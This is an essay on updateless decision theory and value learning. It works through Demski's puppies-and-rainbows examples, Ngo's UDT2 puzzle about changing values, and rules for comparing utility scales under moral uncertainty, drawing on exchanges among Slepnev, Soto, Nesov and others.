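Demski adds a version, with the same structure as the counterfactual mugging, in which nobody cares about other worlds for their own sake. Suppose that in puppy-world Omega simulates rainbow-world and creates or destroys puppies according to what it sees there. Under the puppy hypothesis, only real puppies in puppy-world have value, but what the machine does in rainbow-world now affects how many there are. Say the machine thinks that, if people value puppies, there is a 30% chance of an Omega that adds one puppy for every puppy made in rainbow-world. The effect is then the same as if the hypothesis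 gave rainbow-world's puppies 30% of the usual value.

### Puppies and rainbows, second version

In the first version of Demski's example, the machine did best by making whatever people valued. The second version keeps the same odds and values but makes both hypotheses nosy, meaning that what is valued under each counts exactly as much in the other world as in its own. The machine can still tell within seconds which world it is in.

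| Policy | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 90 + 90 = 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 100 + 100 = 200 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

UDT always makes rainbows, even in puppy-world, where it has conclusive evidence that people value puppies and have no use for rainbows. The bottom two rows are equal because a nosy hypothesis assigns the same utility to one world full of what it favours, whichever world that is, so matching the product to the world adds no utility.

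The updateless agent is now insensitive to evidence, which is the sense of "collapse" that the first version of the example avoided. An updateful agent in puppy-world rules out the rainbow hypothesis and makes puppies, so it now acts differently from the updateless agent.

The machine makes only rainbows because every extra rainbow is worth as much as the one before. Suppose instead that returns diminish, so that devoting a share x of the universe to puppies is worth 90 × √x to people who value puppies, and the remaining share is worth 100 × √(1 − x) to people who value rainbows. The best policy then devotes about 45% of the universe to puppies and 55% to rainbows, in both worlds. That is more obviously a compromise between the two values, but it is just as unresponsive to which of them people hold. (The machine does still respond to evidence about means. If it found that rainbows were impossible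 to make in puppy-world, it would make puppies there.)

### Concern as a likelihood

Full concern for other worlds is an extreme assumption, and one can work out how much concern it takes to stop the learning. Let world i be the world where value hypothesis i is true, and suppose that the agent finds out for certain which world it is in. Let w_ji be the weight that hypothesis j gives to what happens in world i. If hypothesis j is true, a policy f is then worth the sum of w_ji × u_j(f(i)) over all the worlds, so its expected utility is

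EU(f) = Σ_j p_j Σ_i w_ji × u_j(f(i)).

Changing the order of the sums, as in the proof for ordinary value learning, puts everything that depends on the act in world i into one bracket:

EU(f) = Σ_i [ Σ_j p_j × w_ji × u_j(f(i)) ].

The best act in world i is therefore the act a with the largest value of

Σ_j p_j × w_ji × u_j(a).

Here w_ji replaces the probability of the observation in the ordinary case. The more a hypothesis cares about a world, the more weight it gets there, just as a hypothesis gains credibility from an observation that it made likely. If every hypothesis cares only about its own world, then finding out which world the agent is in acts like conclusive evidence, and the agent learns fully. If every hypothesis cares equally about all worlds, w_ji is the same for every i. The discovery then acts like evidence that all the hypotheses predicted equally well, so it gives the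 agent no reason to act differently.

In the puppies and rainbows example, suppose each hypothesis gives weight 1 to its own world and w to the other. In puppy-world, making puppies adds 0.5 × 90 = 45 to expected utility and making rainbows adds 0.5 × w × 100 = 50w, so the machine makes puppies if w is below 0.9. In rainbow-world, making rainbows adds 50 and making puppies adds 45w, so it makes rainbows for any w up to 1.

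| Policy | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 67.5 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 75 | 95 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 47.5 | 85.5 | 95 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the machine learns its values unless people care about other worlds almost as much as about their own. But this threshold is the ratio of 90 to 100, and it depends on the even prior and the similar stakes. If rainbows were worth 250, learning would fail at w = 0.36.

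More evidence doesn't help. Suppose that w is 0.5 and the machine receives one reliable signal after another that people value puppies. The odds in favour of puppies would grow without limit for a Bayesian who began with even odds. The updateless machine instead behaves as if its odds approached two to one, because the rainbow hypothesis keeps half its weight in puppy-world however certain the machine is of being there. If rainbows are worth 250, the machine makes them in puppy-world permanently, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 250 = 62.5 is more than the 45 for puppies.

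Being less nosy doesn't help a hypothesis either. What happens in puppy-world depends on how much the rainbow hypothesis cares about that world. If the rainbow hypothesis is fully nosy and the puppy hypothesis isn't nosy at all, the machine still fills puppy-world with rainbows, by 50 to 45.

In 2018 Demski thought that the damage might be limited, because a hypothesis that put some of its "caring measure" on other worlds would have less left for its own. One can express this by requiring each hypothesis's weights on the worlds to add up to one. A rainbow hypothesis that cares equally about both worlds then gives each a weight of a half. Against a puppy hypothesis that cares only about its own world, rainbows contribute 25 in puppy-world and puppies 45, so the machine makes puppies. The requirement protects the puppy hypothesis here, but not when both hypotheses care equally about both worlds.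 Both contributions are then halved, to 22.5 for puppies and 25 for rainbows, so the machine makes rainbows.

Under the same requirement, the comparison with evidence becomes exact. If two hypotheses each put a fifth of their concern on the other world and the machine knows for certain which world it is in, the four scores are the same as if the hypotheses put all of their concern on their own worlds and the machine's signal were right 80% of the time. In both cases the machine scores 76 by following what it observes.

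*Complete Class* reports a similar result by Andrew Critch about groups whose members differ in both their goals and their beliefs. If a group's policy can't be improved for one member without making another worse off, with each judging by their own beliefs, then it maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Bayes' rule changes the weights as observations come in, so influence shifts towards members who predicted well. The weighting rule for value hypotheses has the same form, with concern in place of prediction. But a group member's probabilities must add up to one, so a member who assigns more probability to one outcome must assign less to another. The definition of a utility function puts no similar limit on concern, and the second version of puppies and rainbows has none, since a nosy hypothesis there counts both worlds in full. Deciding whether to impose a limit means deciding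 how to compare the units of different utility functions, which was also Houlding's difficulty.

### Whether anyone has such values

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, replied to Demski in 2018. He asked whether nosy preferences were something like those of a man who thanks Zeus for telling him that cows have feelings, and adds that he now knows eating them would be wrong even if Zeus had told him they were unfeeling brutes. Slepnev thought this was irrational and not worth modelling.

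Appel answered that this was pretty much what he meant, but that it didn't seem too irrational. He imagined looking at a mathematical universe whose inhabitants had decided that torture was good. He wrote that it would not be obviously irrational to hope that a cosmic ray would flip the sign of some agent's utility function there.

Slepnev then changed his example to one in which someone thanks a computer, HAL, for telling them that cows have feelings. They conclude that eating cows would still be wrong if a glitch had made HAL report the opposite. Slepnev considered this reasoning valid, but it doesn't require nosy preferences. Eating cows is acceptable in one possible world and not in another, HAL's report is imperfect evidence about which world is real, and the agent updates on it in the usual way.

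In Slepnev's Zeus example, the cows themselves are different in the other world. If someone objects to eating cows because they have feelings, that reason doesn't apply where they have none, and if he still objects, he has forgotten why he did. In Appel's universe, the victims suffer as they do here, and only the inhabitants' approval differs. Many people think cruelty is wrong even in a society that approves of it, and they don't seem confused. So Slepnev's objection works against values that ignore the facts they rest on, but not against values that never depended on anyone's approval.

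Slepnev's own framework also allows nosy values. Earlier in the same thread, he recommended doing without probabilities and giving each agent a utility function over "combined outcomes", which specify what happens in every possible world. A vegetarian who objects to meat in all of them can have such a utility function. When two such agents merge without waste, he noted, the merged agent must act on some weighted sum of their utility functions, and the theory doesn't specify the weights.

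Even Appel thought it would be a bad idea in practice to include nosy values in a machine's prior, because they would add "a bunch of extra junk" to our world. If a designer gives an updateless machine a prior over many candidate values, and some of them have preferences about all worlds, the machine's actions in our world will partly serve those candidates, in proportion to how much they care about our world. Demski was less sure whether such values were rational, but agreed that nobody would want a value learner to behave like this. He wanted to know whether combining updatelessness with value learning made this behavior inevitable.

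### Slepnev's result

Slepnev ended that part of the exchange by announcing a recent result about value learning in UDT, which he said worked "very nicely" and didn't have the problem. He doesn't identify the result in the surviving text of his comment. The most likely candidate is *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018). He had posted it about three weeks earlier, and a 13 July comment under Demski's post links to it.

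It concerns the probability of being one person rather than another when there may be many copies of you. Suppose there is a 1 in 11 chance that somebody will make you into 100 copies tomorrow, and otherwise nothing happens. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), as Slepnev uses it, the number of copies in a world doesn't affect its weight, so the odds are 10 to 1 against finding that you are a copy. The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each world by the number of copies in it, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favour. Now suppose you can choose between a dollar for each copy if the copying happens and a dollar for yourself if it doesn't. The better choice is the first under SIA and the second under SSA.

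Everyone then plays again for many rounds, keeping their memories. Slepnev gives an updateless agent a fixed way of valuing its copies, half by SSA's weights and half by SIA's. Although this mixture never changes, copies that remember more rounds with copying than without bet on being copied again, and the others bet against it. This happens because each copy's decision affects only its own descendants. For a copy that remembers five rounds with copying and three without, those descendants get 100 times as much weight under SIA as under SSA, so the copy acts as though it had become almost certain of SIA. To someone who assumes either SSA or SIA, the agent seems to learn that their assumption is true.

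This supports the idea that concern acts like a likelihood, but it doesn't show that nosy values are harmless. The agent seems to learn because SSA and SIA concentrate their concern on different histories. If they spread it in the same way, each copy would bet according to the even mixture, regardless of what it remembered. The rainbow and puppy hypotheses in Demski's second version do spread their concern in the same way. If Slepnev had this result in mind, it covers only hypotheses that concentrate their concern on different histories, and those already behave well.

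A reader of Slepnev's post also questioned how much the resemblance to learning proves. An agent can value money that its copies receive after the coin lands heads–tails–heads, yet place little or no value on money they receive after the next flip, whichever way it lands. Its behaviour then looks like updating, but not like Bayesian updating. The probability of a sequence must equal the sum of the probabilities of its continuations, but how much the agent cares about its copies need not follow that rule.

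### Whether making only rainbows is a mistake

When Demski published the second version of puppies and rainbows in *Geometric UDT*, one reader replied that always making rainbows was the right answer. The reader argued that if both hypotheses really are indifferent between the two worlds, there is no point in finding out which world this is, and one should make whatever takes fewer resources. Another comment in the discussion was that the machine seems wrong because the example leaves out how people settle what to value. On this view, people want to follow a good process for settling it, rather than having Bayesian uncertainty about a "right thing" that exists independently of them, and a well-built machine would follow that process too.

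Demski replied that the even odds could mean two things. If they mean that people want rainbows and puppies equally, he agreed that the machine should make rainbows. If they mean that people are uncertain which of the two they truly value, the best outcome is to satisfy that value, and making only rainbows is a catastrophe if people love puppies. The reader answered that nosiness removes the difference. If uncertain people would be just as happy to impose their true values on versions of themselves who don't share them, they gain nothing, in expectation, from a machine that finds out which values are theirs.

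Demski described his position as somewhat "frequentist". Frequentist statisticians look for methods with guarantees that hold whatever the true value of a quantity is, and Demski wanted a guarantee that holds whatever people's true values are. In his view, people may sensibly prefer an option they know is better by their true values, even if it scores lower by their own explicit estimate.

But making what people value isn't better than making only rainbows by every candidate for the true values. If people value puppies, it scores 90 instead of 0. If they value rainbows and really are nosy, it scores 100 instead of 200, because they lose the rainbows in puppy-world. It comes out at least as good in both cases only if one leaves the other world out of the count, and then the hypotheses are no longer nosy. In an earlier draft that he included with his reply, Demski himself came close to conceding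 this. What his argument does support is a floor. The policy that learns never scores below 90, while the rainbow policy can score nothing at all, and someone who distrusts their prior may reasonably care more about that than about 5 points of expected utility. (His own remedy, a bargain between the hypotheses, secures such a floor.)

The simplest fix is to give nosy hypotheses a prior probability of zero. Demski rejects this because human values may well be nosy. He calls values that aren't nosy "nice neighbors". A reader objected to the name because a nice neighbor in this sense doesn't care if everyone around them is being tortured.

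Another commenter suggested that the designers had misstated the machine's goal. They had told it to maximise "globally" whatever pattern it would find in people's behaviour, when they should have told it to do so "locally". The machine would then prefer its own acts to match the values it observes, and would have no preference about whether they were right by some standard that applies across all worlds. In the weighting rule, this sets every w_ji to zero except where j and i are the same, so the machine learns fully. This change works well if the nosiness came from careless wording of the goal. But if people do care about what happens in simulations, or in worlds that share their suffering but not their values, the machine will ignore that part of what they want. Taken literally, the change may also remove the machine's reason to pay in a counterfactual mugging, since the $10,000 arrives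 in a branch where the machine performs no act that could match the observed values.

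## Whether a learned utility function is just another observation

In Demski's examples, the machine's designer writes down the prior, the value hypotheses and the value-learning procedure before the machine observes anything. People don't start life with such a list. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, took up this difficulty in a short note on LessWrong, asking how an agent can choose its policy from an earlier point of view if it acquired its values only later. Vladimir Nesov and another researcher, Martín Soto, replied to the note.

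### Old beliefs, new values

Ngo's puzzle concerned UDT2, a later variant of UDT for agents that have limited time to think. As he describes it, an agent with utility function U and present state of knowledge Y decides in three steps:

1. It goes back to an earlier state of knowledge X and chooses from there by evidential decision theory. Ngo calls this the non-updated agent.
2. The non-updated agent spends a short time looking for the policy P that has the highest expected U, judging by what it knew in X.
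3. The present agent performs P(Y), the act that the policy assigns to its present state of knowledge.

Ngo found it suspicious that the non-updated agent has the same utility function as the present agent, even though it knows much less and has much less time to think. An agent that has gone back far enough may not know who or where it is, so it is unclear how it could still know what it cares about.

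A case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows what can go wrong. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. Parfit has him sign a document that will give the land away automatically, and that only his wife can revoke. Suppose that he relies on UDT2 instead, and that he has become a conservative by the time he inherits. He sets aside what he has learned since his youth and looks for the policy that best serves his utility function, which now favours keeping the land. He keeps it despite his earlier plan, because UDT2 restores his old beliefs but not his old ideals.

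Ngo first considered withholding the utility function from the non-updated agent. The agent would then choose a policy P(Y, U), which takes a state of knowledge and a utility function as inputs. The young Russian would decide what to do if he is still a socialist when he inherits and what to do if he is a conservative. To compare such policies, he would have to consider how well each serves the utility functions he might come to have. Ngo saw that this means adding up the utilities of what are in effect different agents, and there is no canonical way to do that.

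His second proposal was for the non-updated agent to choose the value-learning procedure as well. V would assign a utility function V(Y) to every state of knowledge Y, in a way that made these functions comparable. The agent would look for the pair (P, V) with the highest value of

Σ Pr(Y | X) × V(Y)[P(Y)],

where Pr(Y | X) is the probability, judged from X, of ending up in Y, and V(Y)[a] is the utility that V(Y) gives to act a.

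Ngo withdrew this in an edit to his note, saying that it didn't work. He gave no reason, but one is visible in the formula. The agent chooses V and also uses V to judge the choice, so it can pick a V that gives doing nothing a utility of a million in every situation, and then do nothing. Capping utilities at 1 wouldn't help, because the agent could pick a V that gives 1 to whatever is easiest and still get the highest possible total. The gardening machine could choose to interpret every complaint about the long grass as a sign that the owner likes long grass. In Armstrong's example, an agent that wanted convenient values had to force an answer out of its programmer, whereas here the agent can choose them itself.

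In Ngo's final version, the agent returns to both an earlier state of knowledge and an earlier set of preferences, U′. U′ includes preferences about how the agent's values should develop. The agent picks the P and V that are best by U′, so the standard for choosing V now comes from outside V. The young Russian might want his ideals to be able to change in response to arguments or closer acquaintance with the peasants, but not in response to the comforts of owning an estate. He would then choose a V that takes into account how he changed his mind.

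Ngo admitted it seemed "kinda wacky" for a non-updated agent to tell its later self to adopt a different utility function. But he doubted that this was any stranger than telling it to adopt a different policy, since everyone acquired their values through some process. He thought the change would make UDT partly an ethical theory.

It is less clear what V contributes once U′ is in place. P already assigns an act to every state of knowledge, so an agent that could work out the whole of P would not need V. V still seems useful in two situations. U′ may assign value to sincerely holding certain values, apart from their effect on what the agent does. Or the non-updated agent may run out of time before it has dealt with every case, and leave its later self some values to fill the gaps. The second situation is probably more important for UDT2, and it fits Ngo's expectation that P and V would turn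 out to be inseparable.

The original puzzle also applies to U′. If the agent goes back to a point when it doesn't know who it is, it may have no settled preferences about how its values should develop either. Ngo's proposal therefore works only for an agent that goes back to a time when it already had such preferences. He ended his note suspicious of the idea that UDT means going back to a non-updated agent and letting it make commitments.

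### A number in the corner of the eye

Soto agreed that UDT's developers hadn't been thinking about changing preferences, but he thought the theory could handle them without alteration. An agent can aim to maximise a variable called U. Dogs and apples then matter to it only as ways of getting more U, and it may later discover that dogs or apples provide a lot of it. Soto suggested treating U as one more thing the agent observes, like a computed number in the corner of its visual field. UDT already specifies how an agent should respond to observations, so it would cover this one too.

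Ngo replied that no such channel exists, because an agent can get from its experiences to a utility function only through some value-learning procedure. This is true of people, at least. To infer the ageing Russian's values from his memories, habits and opinions, somebody has to decide which of his acts were mistakes and how to interpret the different things he said at different ages. Nobody can settle these questions from his behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits one set of values pursued competently and another pursued badly.

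He would still need V even if he could see a number in the corner of his eye. The number might show him how good his present situation is, but to choose he would also have to know what it would have been if he had acted differently. And he would have to know whether he wants to increase the number itself, in which case he should tamper with the display if he can, or something the number only indicates.

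Soto accepted that somebody has to specify V, but he argued that, whatever V Ngo chose, one could fix it at the start, treat its outputs as observations and apply UDT to them. V could even be as general as running a copy of oneself thinking about ethics. The agent would then be uncertain about the result of a computation it hasn't finished, much as one can be about a distant digit of pi.

Mathematically, this answers Ngo's objection. The same construction turned Dewey's value learner into the maximiser of a single function W over histories that include V's output. But V's output differs from the draws at the urn, because what we can infer about the garden's owner from an output of "tidy" depends on how the designer built V.

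### What the charge of collapse amounts to

Soto then asked how Ngo's proposal differed from maximising expected value with moral uncertainty as part of the calculation. In effect, he was objecting that the proposal collapses into a single utility function.

The charge is correct once V is fixed, but it settles little, as the Russian's choice shows. Suppose giving the land away is worth 10 if socialism is right and 0 if conservatism is right, while keeping it is worth 0 if socialism is right and 10 if conservatism is right. As a young man, he thinks there is a 30% chance that he will be a conservative by the time he inherits. The table gives the expected utility of three policies under three versions of V. In the last column, a change of mind is weak evidence for conservatism. V gives conservatism a probability of 0.4 if he becomes a conservative and 0 if he doesn't.

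| Policy | His later views are right by definition | His youthful views are right | A change of mind is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the land away regardless | 7 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Keep the land regardless | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Give it away unless he becomes a conservative | 10 | 7 | 8.2 |

Each column comes from maximising expected utility with a fixed utility function over histories, but the converted Russian should keep his land in the first and give it away in the other two. In the last column he would keep it if V gave conservatism more than 0.5 after his conversion. Deciding what to do about a change of heart requires choosing between these versions of V, and the instruction to maximise expected value doesn't determine which one is right.

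The charge also doesn't apply to the other two senses of collapse. An agent that treats U as an observation can respond to evidence about its values, as the Russian does under the first version of V. It can also act differently from an agent that updates. If V outputs that only money matters, the updateless agent still pays in the counterfactual mugging and the updateful agent still refuses, although both maximise expected value.

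UDT by itself may not involve maximising expected utility. The prior fixes the probabilities of all the possible worlds, so each policy amounts to a lottery with the same probabilities but different prizes. An agent could rank these lotteries and pick the best without having a utility function that it multiplies by probabilities. Representing the ranking as expected-utility maximisation requires further assumptions about the ranking. Wei Dai's designer gives the agent such a utility function at the start, and Soto's suggestion keeps it.

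Soto had doubts about his own model. He thought it was a good model only of "completely crystallized rigid values". Real agents, he wrote, build up their values gradually while their concepts and ways of planning also develop, and putting this messy process inside V hides it. He suggested it would be more natural to model U as floating freely inside the agent's logical inductor (a device that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical claims), where the agent's arbitrary aesthetic preferences would shape it. He also thought that the expected value framework breaks down for an agent without a fairly fixed notion of value, partly because such an agent would make sacrifices for worlds in which it cares about things that are easy to provide. Ngo was willing to accept such sacrifices in some cases.

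The development of concepts is a hard problem because an agent must be able to describe value hypotheses before it can list them and give each a probability. A small child can't give socialism a probability of 0.3, since the child lacks the concept of property needed to understand it. Philosophers who study belief face the same difficulty. A person can give probabilities only to possibilities they can tell apart, and a new concept adds to these. Bayes' rule moves probability between possibilities already on the list, but it doesn't determine how much to give to new ones.

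A V that runs a copy of the agent thinking about ethics formally avoids this problem, because nobody has to write down the possible results in advance. But the non-updated agent still has to compare policies by their expected results. If it can't imagine what the copy might conclude, its estimates will be close to guesses, and there is little reason for a policy based on them to overrule what the agent thinks later.

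Ngo raised a related worry about mathematical facts in the same discussion. He compared a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether the millionth digit of pi is odd with one that depends on whether there are infinitely many primes. One can imagine not knowing the digit while the rest of one's mind stays the same. Somebody who doubted that there are infinitely many primes would have to differ in many other ways, including in their ability to do mathematics, so it is less clear what Omega would be predicting. Values seem more like the primes. If the young Russian had been a conservative, he would probably also have had different friends and different beliefs about peasants. Writing a policy that takes U as a separate input means assuming that one can change U and leave the rest alone.

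### Nesov's unchanging preference

Nesov thought that Ngo had misunderstood the purpose of UDT2. He wrote that the people developing it assumed an agent should keep an unchanging preference, separate from its knowledge. Going back to an earlier state of knowledge was a way to preserve the preference that went with it. On this view, a "current" utility function that differs from the original is a bug, and it has no effect on an agent that adopts UDT, so the converted Russian should give the land away because he should still act on the preference he had as a young man.

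His reason was that updating makes an agent stop caring about the possibilities it has ruled out. Ngo objected that an agent that updates stops considering those possibilities but may still care about them in principle. Nesov answered that an agent that stopped considering them would behave exactly like one that stopped caring about them, so one could just as well describe the agent that updates as having different preferences about those possibilities, or none.

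The formula for expected utility supports Nesov here, because it multiplies the probability of each world by its utility. Setting either one to zero removes the world from the decision. Suppose that an agent sees tails in the counterfactual mugging and, as a result, comes to value money in the heads branch only w times as much as money in its own. UDT2 as Ngo describes it restores the probability of heads to 1/2 but leaves the new values in place. Paying is then worth

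1/2 × w × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100,

which is positive only if w is above 0.01. If the agent no longer cares about the heads branch at all, it refuses, just as it would have done if it had updated on the coin. Restoring the prior therefore protects an agent's commitments only if its values don't drift in the meantime.

But this doesn't show that an agent must ignore everything it learns about its values. An unchanging preference can be conditional. The young Russian might have a fixed preference for doing whatever he would favour after living among the peasants for ten years, and he would have to live there to find out what that is. Nesov accepted that an agent may not know its own preference. He said that people usually left out this complication, and he called the fixed preference a simplifying assumption. Ngo agreed about the history, but thought it misleading to assume that an agent has its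 prior and its utility function from the beginning.

Nesov also preferred a less extreme form of updatelessness, in which the agent decides as if it knew only a little less than it does now and chooses a policy only for the medium term. He was thinking of knowledge rather than values, but going back less far would also help with Ngo's puzzle, since an agent is more likely to remember what it cared about last year than to know what it cared about before it had any experience.

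Ngo's later description of commitments shows the drawbacks a fixed preference can have. He pictured an agent as a group of subagents that vote on its decisions. The agent makes a commitment by letting one subagent stop learning but keep its vote. That subagent takes up storage space and sometimes votes stupidly. Ngo compared this to trauma, and acknowledged that the comparison was provocative. Someone who flies into a rage at a certain kind of mistreatment is harder to mistreat in that way, much as Alice's readiness to hunt Bob down deters thieves. But people whom society frightened into conformity when they were young may go on conforming long after they have better options. Ngo thought updateless commitments had the same fault, because the agent makes them before it has worked out the alternatives.

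### Learning a value and changing one

Whether the Russian's conversion should matter seems to depend on whether he learned something or merely changed. Armstrong describes value learning as an agent's selection of the values it will come to possess, which is compatible with both. One model he mentions gives the agent a probability distribution over different values, which it updates on new information, and this suits learning. Another treats the agent as a series of separate agents, which allows a later agent's values to simply differ from an earlier one's.

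One test is conservation of expected ethics, the rule that an agent can't expect its values to move in a particular direction. In the last column of the table, the young Russian gives conservatism a prior probability of 0.12, because there is a 30% chance that his later probability will be 0.4 and it will otherwise be 0. This obeys the rule, so he can regard his possible conversion as evidence. If he were certain that comfort would make him a conservative whatever the merits of conservatism, his conversion wouldn't be evidence, and his probability should stay at 0.12 however strongly he felt then.

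Another test is whether the order of events matters. A Bayesian who receives the same evidence in a different order ends up with the same probabilities, unless the order is itself informative. But people's values may well depend on order. A man who reads socialist pamphlets before he inherits an estate may end up with different ideals from one who inherits first, even if both eventually have the same experiences. If so, at least one of them was not just learning about a fixed standard.

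Nesov's position suggests a third test, in which the agent sets aside its current values and works out its values again from its original standard and everything it has observed. If the agent has only learned, it gets the same values back and loses nothing by ignoring the current ones, but if it has changed in some other way, the two sets differ. However, a person may never have had an original standard definite enough for this test.

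The distinction also affects what the agent tries to become, as it did for the agent that could force its programmer's answer. If the young man's later views are right by definition, and keeping the land is less trouble than giving it away, he has a reason to move to the estate early to make sure he becomes a conservative. If there is an independent fact about which view is right, he gains nothing by making himself a conservative.

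Some experiences both teach people about their values and change those values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what being a parent is like for them until they become one, and that becoming one may also change what they want. A new father who now cares less about his career may have discovered that he was wrong about what matters, or his priorities may have changed. He may have no way to tell which happened, but a V that handles his case still has to include an assumption about it.

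Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, offers a way of choosing that doesn't treat such changes as discoveries. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he argues that people should combine their present probabilities with a weighted average of the utility functions of their past, present and future selves. UDT2 does nearly the reverse, combining old probabilities with the present utility function alone. If the Russian gives his younger self a weight of 0.6 and his older self 0.4, giving the land away is worth 6 and keeping it is worth 4, so he gives it away even after he becomes a conservative.

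These figures match the ones after his conversion in the last column of the table, where 0.4 was the probability that conservatism is right. If he later discovered that only comfort had made him a conservative, that probability should fall to its prior value of 0.12, but the weight could stay at 0.4, because his older self would still have to live without the land.

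## Giving up resources for values one might have had

An updateless value learner can choose differently from a Bayesian even if none of its value hypotheses is nosy. The proof that they choose alike assumed that the agent's payoff in one branch doesn't depend on what it would have done in another. This assumption fails when a deal links branches in which the agent has different values.

In his exchange with Soto, Ngo introduced the idea using two agents whose values never change. In world L lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in world P it is the other way round. A paperclip maximiser finds itself in world L, where a lollipop maximiser asks for all its resources. Before it knew which world they were in, the lollipop maximiser had committed to giving all its own resources to paperclip maximisers in world P, as long as they would do the same for it in world L.

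Suppose each agent can use its resources to make either 10 of the easy good or 1 of the hard one, and that the two worlds were equally likely beforehand. The table shows how many paperclips there will be.

| Paperclip maximiser's policy | World P | World L | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its resources | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Join the deal | 20 | 0 | 10 |

An updateful agent in world L refuses to give up its only paperclip, since it would gain nothing there by doing so. A UDT agent gives up the paperclip, just as it pays in the counterfactual mugging, provided that the lollipop maximiser can tell who would have done so.

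The deal is worth joining under a wide range of priors. If world P had prior probability r, the paperclip maximiser expects 1 + 9r paperclips from keeping its resources and 20r from joining, so joining is better whenever r is above 1/11. The lollipop maximiser can do the same calculation with the worlds reversed. Both favour the deal as long as each world had a prior probability above about 9%, without having to decide how many lollipops a paperclip is worth.

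### The same deal inside one agent

Ngo thought that giving resources to the lollipop maximiser was basically equivalent to making sacrifices for worlds in which one cares about easy things. The comparison is easier to judge in a constructed case with only one agent. The agent assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about its values and will soon learn which is true. Its resources are worth 100 if it has the easy values and 1 if it has the hard values. A predictor will double the resources in the easy case, but only if it predicts that the agent would give them up in the hard case.

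| Policy | Easy values | Hard values | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the hard case | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Refuse | 100 | 1 | 50.5 |

A UDT agent that knows it has the hard values gives up everything it owns to benefit values it now knows it doesn't have. A Bayesian who has learned the same thing refuses, although she would have signed a binding contract to give everything up if offered one before she found out.

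In Ngo's example, the paperclip maximiser gives up one paperclip in world L and gains ten in world P, so before it knows which world it is in, the deal is good by its own standard. In the one-agent case, by contrast, the hard values lose 1 unit and gain nothing in any world. The argument for giving up the resources rests entirely on counting the easy values' gain of 100 units as more than the hard values' loss of 1.

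That comparison depends on how the two utility functions are scaled, and Ngo saw no canonical rule for choosing the scale. Multiplying the hard-values utility function by 1,000 leaves all the preferences it represents unchanged, but refusing is now worth 50 + 500 = 550 while paying is still worth 100, so UDT refuses. The switch from paying to refusing happens when the multiplier passes 100, the point at which the resources matter equally under both hypotheses.

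Changing the units also has the same effect as changing the prior, because expected utility depends only on the product of each hypothesis's probability and utility. An agent that considers the two hypotheses equally likely and multiplies the hard values by 1,000 makes the same choices as one that keeps the original units and considers the hard values 1,000 times as likely as the alternative.

Some value-learning problems have the same solution whatever units utility is measured in. In the first version of Demski's puppies and rainbows, a machine with a perfect signal makes whichever one people value, because that policy is best under each hypothesis. In the one-agent deal, giving up resources is best under one hypothesis and keeping them is best under the other, so the agent cannot choose without a common scale for utility under the two hypotheses.

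### Finding a common scale

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in studying how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. This works only if the theories share a scale, and the book includes an example of two theories that seem not to.

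Matching the scales of two moral theories using cases where they agree on relative value can give contradictory exchange rates. Utilitarianism counts a year of good life equally whoever gets it, while prioritarianism gives more weight to people who have had less. Suppose a drug would give each of two people of the same age nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Both theories imply that saving both people is twice as good as saving one, so we could match the scales by treating the value of saving one person as equal on both. If the people are 16, saving one adds 9 utilitarian units and √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit, so a prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units. If they are 64, saving one still adds 9 utilitarian units but only about 0.54 prioritarian units, so a prioritarian unit is worth about 17 utilitarian units.

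For theories that really are incomparable, MacAskill and colleagues look for a rule that gives each theory an equal say. They reject Ted Lockhart's proposal, which rescales the theories so that they all give their best options the same score and their worst options the same score. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing ten billion people to live in agony to saving ten billion lives. If one applies Lockhart's rule to all conceivable options, a single lie is as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second, so Sophie mustn't lie to a murderer at her door even to save her family.

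Their own rule equalises the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. A theory that puts almost every option at the top or bottom of its range has a large variance for that range, so the rule shrinks its scores. MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments for the rule. First, a theory that scores all options equally has no influence on a choice, and any other theory's distance from the nearest such flat theory is its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Second, they show that if one starts with no idea how credence will be divided, only equalising the variance ensures that a tiny increase in credence in any theory produces the same gain by that theory's own standard.

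They tentatively prefer to apply the rule only to the options in the decision at hand. The one-agent deal has two policies, so Lockhart's rule and the variance rule give the same result. Both treat the 100 units at stake under the easy values as equal to the 1 unit at stake under the hard values. If the two hypotheses have equal priors, paying and refusing tie. Otherwise, the agent does whatever is best under the hypothesis with the higher prior. Multiplying one utility function by 1,000 has no effect, which is the purpose of such rules.

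A small change to the case breaks the tie. Suppose the agent could also destroy its resources whichever values it has, and the rules treat all three policies alike. The last two columns show each policy's score at even odds, with the score for destruction set to zero.

| Policy | Easy values | Hard values | Lockhart's rule | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the hard case | 200 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.22 |
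| Refuse | 100 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Destroy the resources | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent now refuses because of an option that nobody would take. Under the easy values, the gap between paying and refusing has shrunk from the whole range of scores to half of it, while under the hard values refusing still beats paying by the whole range.

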